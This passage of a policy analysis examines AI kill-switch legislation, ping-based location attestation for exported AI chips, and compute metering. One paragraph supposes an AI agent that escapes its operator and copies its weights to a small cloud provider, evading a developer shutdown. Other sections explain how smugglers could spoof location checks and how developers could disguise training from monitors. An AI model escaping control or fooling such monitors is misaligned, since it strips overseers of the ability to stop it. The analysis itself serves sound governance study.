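| Litigation | Usually after complying | After the shutdown |
| Speed | Hours in the June case | Potentially seconds |
| Theft | A thief needs the developer's credentials | A thief can also use the government's credentials |
| Error | Staff can question a mistake before acting | A mistake takes effect at once |
| Political abuse | Possible, with the company as a witness | Possible, and easier to hide |

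The nearest precedent is the wiretap that a telephone company's employee has to start. In both cases, the government needs the operator to act, and intruders can break into the operator's system, as Salt Typhoon did with telephone companies. But a wiretap usually begins with a court order, while under the draft AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could issue an order without going to court first. A court might become involved later, if the company asked for review or the Attorney General sued to enforce the order.

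Unlike a wiretap, a shutdown is public. Anthropic published its objections on the evening the letter arrived, and customers could see that the models were unavailable. Suspending individual accounts would be less visible. The draft would require the company to notify users affected by an emergency order where practicable, but it has no such rule for accounts that the Secretary merely identifies as risky. A company's list of those accounts would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, for the same reason that wiretap records are.

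The right to refuse is weaker than it looks in the table. Anthropic thought the June directive was wrong and obeyed it within hours. Under the bill, refusal could cost $20 million a day while the company waited for a court. A very short deadline also leaves staff little time to do more than comply. If companies responded by having software automatically suspend accounts on the government's list of suspect accounts, no employee would have to act each time, and the arrangement would become exceptional access.

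A technical switch is not necessarily faster than an order to the developer. The chip licences that Petrie proposed could take a day or a week to run out, while Anthropic turned its models off the same evening it was ordered to. An order can only work that fast when the company is cooperative, within the government's reach and in control of the model. A government has the best reason to want its own switch where an order would do little, such as against a hostile developer abroad or copies of published weights.

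An operator can correct an official's error, but it can also widen an order's effect. The directive named foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, and presumes that the change was for compliance. With that data, Anthropic could apply a future order more narrowly, but the company and anyone who broke into its records would also know more about its customers.

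The bill's third required capability raises the same trade-off. If a developer can suspend one account, it may not have to shut down a whole model, and everyone else can keep using it. But the same capability makes it easier for the government to act against one person, and fewer people would notice.

Technical design does little to prevent political abuse in either case. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. These facts do not prove a political motive, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its filter. But a company can't easily tell whether such an order is a safety decision or a punishment. Anthropic supports a government power to block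 unsafe releases, but it objected that this action lacked a transparent statutory process.

Governments can sometimes get what they want without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. When a request is informal, the company has no order to appeal, and the public may not know that the government intervened.

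The directive also alarmed foreign governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, who warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, a US presidential memorandum had told the national security agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable AI that their missions relied on. The US government then made Anthropic cut off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

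Abelson and colleagues had raised the same jurisdiction problem about encryption keys. In this case the foreign users depended on a company that had to obey American law, so no key or backdoor was involved. Removing every technical switch from the model would not have protected them.

### Could the power to shut down AI be dangerous?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. They consider all three dangerously unclear. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about the first, since the Secretary gives the order and the company carries it out, but less clear about the other two. An order could affect anything from one account to a whole model, and an unintended goal with no serious consequences could be enough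 to trigger it.

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request. Senator Rand Paul objected, citing the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, and Bolt (2026) defended his decision in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

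The best argument that a kill switch creates danger is that people depend on the system. If hospitals and electricity companies build a model into their work, turning it off could hurt more people than the incident that prompted the order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage, and compares cutting the power to a single chip with cutting it to a whole data centre. It recommends looking for the least disruptive way to stop an incident.

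Lieu has publicly defended the bill as common sense. He has also asked the industry whether it would prefer one federal rule or fifty state ones, but that question does not address the danger of a mistaken shutdown. The bill does more to address it. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and options such as switching operations to a backup or an earlier model. Any emergency order would have to be proportionate.

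These safeguards are useful but incomplete. The duty to consider infrastructure applies to the rules and is not repeated for emergency orders, though an order that ignored a hospital's needs might well be disproportionate. The company would notify users only after receiving the order, when their systems might already be failing. A power grid regulator could usefully ask grid operators to test a backup long before any order arrives.

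Even a careful order might go to the wrong company. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents need different switches, and that the model's developer does not always own the switch. If a criminal misuses an online model, the developer can close the account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to act together to stop it. An emergency order under the draft would bind only the covered company at issue. Suppose an agent had copied its weights to a small cloud provider. The developer could shut down its own servers within minutes and truthfully confirm that it had obeyed, while the copy kept running on machines the developer did not control.

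## Location attestation for exported chips

An order to switch off a model works only on a company the government can reach. American officials can't send one to a firm in China that runs smuggled chips, and they often don't know where those chips are. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of them were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

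Location attestation could help officials notice when exported chips have been diverted. A chip provides signed evidence of roughly where it is, and someone investigates if the evidence does not fit the chip's approved destination. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require such evidence or a substitute for it, such as an inspection. As drafted, the bill does not create exceptional access, because it would let an outsider learn roughly where a chip is but not read, change or stop the chip's work. Opponents nevertheless compare it with the Clipper chip.

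### How a ping limits the distance

The main technical method is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. It depends on "landmarks", trusted servers at known places around the world. A check works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns the result.
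3. The landmark stops the clock and verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal, T is the round-trip time and p is the time the chip needs to prepare its answer. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

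Suppose that the signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds after subtracting the processing time. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the signal stayed in ordinary fibre. An owner who sent the signal part of the way by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, could answer in the same time from somewhat farther away. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away by any route.

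Processing time calls for similar caution, so a careful verifier subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could answer, or nothing at all. If the landmark subtracts two milliseconds for signing but the owner has found a way to sign in half a millisecond, the fibre calculation will place the chip 150 kilometres nearer than it should.

With cautious values for signal speed and processing time, an owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply or routing it indirectly, but can't make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher, Grunewald, as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has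 been smuggled, because network congestion can cause the same delay.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia, close to a landmark in Singapore, but smugglers take it to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from that landmark. A signal from the landmark to the chip and back would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light, whereas a chip in the right place on a good connection might respond in one or two. Checks from several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

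AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and that a chip's owner could fake them.

Published accuracy figures vary. CAIS Action Fund, which is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety and supports the bill, gives about 50 miles. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A third of a millisecond of unexplained delay in fibre adds 20 miles to the estimated distance, so 20-mile accuracy requires a nearby landmark and a very direct connection. That accuracy would normally be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same town.

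### Whose key and whose customer

The response time measures the distance to whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler gains nothing by leaving an ordinary computer beside the landmark, because the computer has to forward each challenge to the real chip, which adds delay. But if the smuggler extracts the key and copies it to that computer, the computer can answer immediately while the chip is used in China.

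Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to defeat location checks that rely on a stored key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small tests, their prototype recognised chips it had already fingerprinted with up to 100% accuracy. This is encouraging, but recognising genuine chips is easier than detecting a smuggler's imitation.

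A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be in a server that belongs to Google's regional cloud business or to a Chinese shell company. A Chinese customer can also rent time on a chip over the internet without moving it, which a ping would not detect.

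### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of pings with the alternatives. The study covers five families of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections in which the owner mails in the chip
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

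CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating in each one what a method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take, so it helps that the result does not depend on one guess, though it still depends on the assumptions the scenarios shared. CSET also expects pings to scale better as the number of chips grows, and would keep physical inspections for investigating leads from pings.

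CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, let companies choose among suitable methods at first, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks. The chip designers could run them, but they would have a conflict of interest because they earn money on every chip sold, including those that end up in the wrong country.

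In the study, CSET endorses pings with reservations. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks people have not considered enough. Voltgrid News reports two of them, that pings have limited accuracy and that they cannot show who is using a chip. Feldgoise says it is "unknowable" how much smuggling the added expense would deter.

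### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software that does part of this job. The company says it introduced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It was optional for data-centre operators at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify their identity and location for BIS audits. According to Voltgrid, Reuters described the technology as a way to stop illegal diversion.

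The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent sends measurements such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's configuration, and Nvidia has published its source code so customers can check what it collects. On newer chips, the service also runs an attestation check daily or on demand. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports the monitoring but not the attestation.

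Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the service locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays. If so, the method resembles ping-based verification, though an unsigned reply from an older chip is weaker evidence than a signed one.

Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside an audit.

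The tool makes it harder to argue that location checks are technically impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Such checks remain unproven against determined smugglers, whom a commercial monitoring tool does not normally have to withstand.

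### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (WTFVote, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered a full version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). An article reproduced by Senator Banks' office in July reported that the Senate's defence bill might also include the act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November, Rehman expected the final defence bill in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026), so the details of the June text may still change.

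Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", defined as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The March version, which Rehman quotes, applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text instead ties it to what Commerce recommends after a study, which gives the department more discretion to set a weaker requirement.

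A chip security mechanism does not have to involve a signal. The permitted kinds include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce decides can demonstrate, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

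The bill uses "attestation" to mean a promise made by the company rather than a signature made by a chip. An American company can use this option only if it certifies that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Audits and company statements would both suit a data centre that deliberately has no outside connection. Rehman objects that audits need only be "periodic" and not random, so a smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could prepare the site. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could vary by region and company.

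### Who would receive the data

The bill does not give BIS a continuous feed of chip locations. It does not specify who operates the landmarks, so the regular results might go to the chip designer, a contractor or BIS itself.

The 2025 bill would have made exporters notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The June text instead lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, allowing a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

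That is a lower threshold, and the difference matters because a slow reply cannot show that a chip has moved, only that the landmark cannot rule it out. An exporter could reasonably have treated one slow reply as a network fault under the 2025 wording, but under the June wording it might have to report a persistent fault to BIS even if nobody had touched the chip. But a smuggler could not avoid a report simply by disconnecting the chip, since silence would also be a failure to confirm.

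The June text also lets Commerce itself verify a foreign chip's owner and location, and keep a record of where every covered chip is and who uses it. The department could require anyone involved in designing, selling, exporting or guarding the chips to supply this information.

CAIS Action Fund says of an earlier version of the bill that companies would keep the location data unless they found a problem, and that the bill "does not permit government surveillance". The second claim is too strong for the June text, which would permit Commerce to build the full record, though it might never do so.

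### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. The June text provides that nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware and mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. CAIS Action Fund quotes the same wording on kill switches and geofencing from an earlier version.

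It also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. That overstates the clause, which only rules out reading the law as requiring kill switches and does not ban them. The June text also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers untouched, so a later government might cite them as authority to add a geofence. A firm prohibition would have to bar Commerce from requiring a disabling mechanism under any export-control law.

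Even so, without the clause, an official might argue that the best way to secure a chip against diversion was to make it useless in the wrong country. Under the bill as drafted, a chip that fails a check may be reported, but it keeps working. The government has to use ordinary enforcement, such as an investigation, to act against its owner.

### The "Clipper 2.0" charge

In an article about the 2025 bill, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites Clipper as a warning against mandating intentional vulnerabilities. It argues that location checks could lead to a backdoor that attackers might use to disable American chips. Like Nvidia, it wrongly describes the 1994 flaw in Clipper as a way for outsiders to get in.

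The article's argument about kill switches was better supported at the time. The 2025 Senate bill would have required officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That study could have led to a mandate, and the article pointed out that CNAS and RAND had already proposed operating licences. The June text omits that phrase but still calls for a study of methods to prevent "unauthorized use", which could be read broadly.

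CAIS Action Fund replies to the "Clipper Chip 2.0" charge that pings, unlike Clipper, need no new hardware, cannot read a chip's data, and would be part of an open process run by companies. The point about data is by far the most important. A ping returns only a signature and a delay, so someone who stole a landmark's credentials would not obtain a customer's prompts or a model's weights.

Location attestation needs no new hardware, which makes it cheaper and easier to correct. This matters less than CAIS Action Fund suggests, because software can also stop a chip or copy its data. Openness is useful too, but CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented" access, a definition that would exclude even a remote stop command if it were openly announced.

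The four questions give a clearer answer. The table applies them to the three kinds of mechanism that the bill names.

| Question | Audit | Company statement | Ping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The auditor | The company that controls the chips | Whoever runs the landmarks |
| Can they use it without an act by the operator? | No, because someone has to let the auditor in | Usually not, because the operator makes or supports the statement | Probably, once the operator has installed the software |
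| What does it do? | Reports which chips are on site | Reports that the chips are accounted for | Reports the chip's approximate location |
| Would it exist without the mandate? | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Pings come closest to exceptional access because the chip could answer them automatically, perhaps many times a day, without anyone at the data centre deciding to cooperate. In that respect they resemble Clipper more than a CALEA wiretap. But the outsider learns only the chip's location. The operator can also block the pings, at the risk of an investigation, and the chip will keep running, whereas a chip that needed an operating licence would stop.

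All three mechanisms already exist in some form. BIS checks overseas customers, companies keep inventories, and Nvidia has Fleet Intelligence. A law could still make these checks universal and bring their results together in one place. Nvidia made its tool compulsory for some customers while Congress was considering the bill, so it is hard to know what the company would have done without that pressure.

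### Remaining risks to privacy and security

The record Commerce could keep would be valuable to spies, as the wiretap records were to Salt Typhoon. It would list the location and user of nearly every advanced American AI chip abroad, and so show which foreign companies and governments were building large AI systems and where. A saboteur could use it as a list of targets. Imprecise ping locations would offer little protection if the record also named the data centre's owner.

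Keeping the results with several companies would avoid creating a single target for hackers, but CSET has a good reason for wanting one body to be responsible for each chip. When a chip passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, each may assume that another is tracking it. As a compromise, an independent organisation could hold the full list and send BIS only the cases that fail a check, though it would still need strong protection against hackers.

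CAIS Action Fund argues that location is much less revealing than what Nvidia's monitoring tools already collect, since power measurements can indicate when a company is training a model. This is a fair defence of a simple location ping, but it is less convincing if operators meet the requirement by installing Fleet Intelligence, because they would then send Nvidia the power measurements too. Operators who already use the tool would lose little privacy, but those who had avoided it for secrecy would lose more, which is a good argument for allowing a separate program that handles only location.

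The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's concern about attack surface also holds, though less strongly. A mistake in location software with wide privileges could let an intruder reach the rest of the server. CAIS Action Fund replies that chips can reuse their existing attestation features and keep the location check separate from customers' work. Both measures would reduce the risk but can't remove it. The exemption for chips in the United States may not protect them if manufacturers install the same software everywhere.

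An attacker could misuse the location check without breaking into a chip. Anyone able to slow a data centre's network could make its lawful chips look too far away, and the owner might then have to explain to BIS why hundreds of them had failed the check. Repeating the checks from several landmarks over several days would make this harder, and the bill's allowance of time for repairs would also help.

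Foreign distrust may be harder to address. Governments may object to an American agency keeping a register of their computing, and the June text requires Commerce to clarify how its rules can apply in countries whose laws restrict the export of data. Some may also suspect that tracking comes with a means of control. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report on the Chinese regulator's 2025 meeting with Nvidia about claims of both location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's H20 chips. The two features are very different by the four questions, but a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip with location tracking lacks remote shutdown. Customers can inspect the agent's source code, which Nvidia has published, but not the firmware inside the chip.

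## Usage metering of computation

Usage metering records how much computation a chip or customer performs, and sometimes what kind. A location check does not show whether a chip's owner is training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Regulators want metering mainly because some AI rules apply only above a set number of training operations, and without a meter they have to rely on the developer's own count.

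*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues based on a 2024 workshop, separates three kinds of metering. They differ in what an outsider learns:

- totals, such as chip-hours or the number of operations
- workload type, such as whether the chips are training a model or running one, and at what scale
- verifiable detail, meaning evidence from which someone can check claims about a particular training run, such as which data went into it

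A total is about as revealing as an electricity bill. Verifiable detail can involve the model itself.

### A worked total

The basic calculation is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and runs at 40% utilisation because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

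10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

That is just under a third of 10²⁶, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. At the same rate, the developer would need about 289 days to reach that threshold. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after 29 days.

The cloud company's bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours but not the utilisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes a theoretical estimate, which combines the bill with an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which is based on measurements of the hardware. The theoretical estimate is crude but can still give an upper limit. Even at 100% utilisation, these chips could have performed only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer can't have reached 10²⁶ on them, provided the peak speed is right for the type of arithmetic used.

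The assumptions matter more near a threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the round speed used above, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so a customer with 40,000 might also exceed the threshold.

A total also gives only an upper limit on the size of any one job, since the same chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones, and it is incomplete if the customer uses several suppliers. If four cloud companies each hosted a quarter of the example run, each would record less than 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total, because a developer that moves from one company to the next between stages of training still needs a large cluster at each stage.

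### What a total misses

Thresholds rest on the idea that more training computation produces a more capable model. This is still broadly true, but the relationship has weakened. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even a perfect meter would have missed all of those models if it flagged only training runs that reached 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

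In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. backslashN added that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another commenter pointed out that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to monitor many more companies.

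Some computation never appears in a model's own training total. Ansari's list of ways around thresholds includes distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, and spending more computation when the model is used. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that software and hacking tasks that take people longer also needed more tokens (fragments of text), based on the fewest tokens any agent it observed had needed to solve each task. What a model can do therefore depends partly on its user's budget.

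Research is another large omission. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most went to research and development, which can involve many experiments that are each far below any threshold.

A regulator may now learn more from a company's total computing, divided by purpose, than from the size of its largest training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job in chip-hours, classify it, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. Anthropic has voluntarily started publishing such figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing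 in one week of July, and research driven by AI used about 12%.

### Where the meter sits

| Meter | What it records | Who sees the reading first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The cloud company | Misses chips that developers own and chips rented elsewhere |
| Data-centre telemetry | Power, network traffic, how busy each chip is | The data centre's operator | A customer can reshape a job to look like something else |
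| On-chip counter | Operations or clock cycles | Whoever controls the server's software, unless the chip protects the count | The owner may tamper with it |
| External power meter | Electricity use | Whoever owns the meter | Someone has to install and guard it on site |

Cloud companies already keep billing records, and Heim and colleagues found in interviews that these companies often also collect telemetry to keep their clusters working properly. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. On-chip metering had no working prototype as of April 2026. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

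O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that applies attestation to a meter. The meter counts clock cycles, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, which is a walled-off part of the processor that the server's other software can't alter. The chip signs the count.

The signature proves that a genuine chip produced the reading. It doesn't prove that every chip sent one, and an owner with 15,000 chips could submit perfect readings from 10,000 of them. The paper's remedy is to verify which chips are connected to one another as well. (The same counter could drive an operating licence, which would turn a report into a means of control.)

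The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic. They would be the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest against a dishonest owner because Nvidia built them for debugging.

### Telling training from other work

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of whether developers could disguise training as something else. Three studies have since tested this, and they suggest that disguise is possible but often expensive.

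Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise AI training. It was right 98.2% of the time without access to any code, data or model weights. It also flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a cloud company with 10,000 non-training jobs would get around 300 false alarms unless it checked only its largest customers. When training jobs were disguised in the ways hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

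These readings pass through software on the server. A cloud company monitoring its tenants can accept this because it controls that software. But a data-centre owner who wanted to deceive a regulator could replay readings from a harmless job, so metering for regulators would need tamper-resistant hardware.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most successful was to train only a small add-on to the model and mix this training with inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98%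 of the time with an extra rule aimed at it. The largest model tested had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has.

A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that used the pattern to catch at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such recordings, so that rate alone would produce about three false alarms a day.

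Over a full day, with a much stricter limit on false alarms, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise. That disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle, and in small experiments it required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. These figures are promising, but the power data came from a simulation. The detector also detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

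### Checking a training run afterwards

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the best-known early proposal for verifiable detail. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change completely if anyone alters the file, and from which nobody can work back to the contents. The check would work as follows:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip makes a hash of the model weights in its memory. It stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
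2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including saved copies of the weights and a record of the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose a sample of chips and collect their hashes.
4. The developer shows which training run each hash came from, and the two sides repeat parts of the run to confirm that the recorded data and settings really lead from one saved copy to the next.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one used in the run about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This assumes the country has declared all its chips.

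According to Ansari, Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale, though they can prove a claim without revealing anything else. Shavit suggested repeating the calculations on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, and left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work. Ansari says such protocols are still at the research stage.

### Which meters give an outsider access

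The four questions give different results depending on what leaves the building and who sends it.

| Question | Totals sent by the operator | Outsider's power probe | Hashes of model weights | Content available on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The operator | The probe's owner | The verifier, but the developer holds the records that explain the hashes | The outsider |
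| Can they use it without an act by the operator? | No | Yes, once it is installed | They can collect hashes sent automatically, but cannot check the run | Yes |
| What does it do? | Reports a fact | Reports a fact, though a sensitive probe may expose content | Reports a fact | Reads content |
| Would it exist without the mandate? | Mostly | Rarely, apart from ordinary electricity meters | No | No |

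An operator that sends in its own usage totals is only filing a report. A cloud company can see its customers' totals without asking them, but it learns only what it needs for billing, and a regulator still has to get the figures from the company.

The power probe is harder to classify. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, and others in which they reconstructed users' text. An outsider whose probe could do that would have exceptional access, even if the law had authorised the probe only to detect training. The risk depends heavily on how much detail the probe records. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and the simulated meter of Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second for the whole building. A regulator who wants to know only whether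 a site is training should use the lowest sampling rate that can detect it.

Hashes reveal very little by themselves. Someone who already had a copy of a model could use an ordinary hash to confirm that a chip was running it, but mixing a secret random number into each hash would prevent this. If the firmware instead sent complete copies of the weights to a government server, officials could run the model, and so could anyone who broke into the server. That server would be AI's closest equivalent to Clipper's key databases. A live connection, even one the law called a meter, would also be exceptional access if it let a regulator read training data or customers' prompts at will.

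### Trade secrets

Developers may object that detailed readings would help their competitors, and there is good evidence that they take this danger seriously. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

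Even the total amount of computation a developer uses can be sensitive. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. A competitor who knows the true figure and can see how good the model is can work out how efficient Anthropic's methods are. But Anthropic chose to publish a rough version of that figure, and its financial filing gave a broad breakdown of its computing costs, so not every total needs protection.

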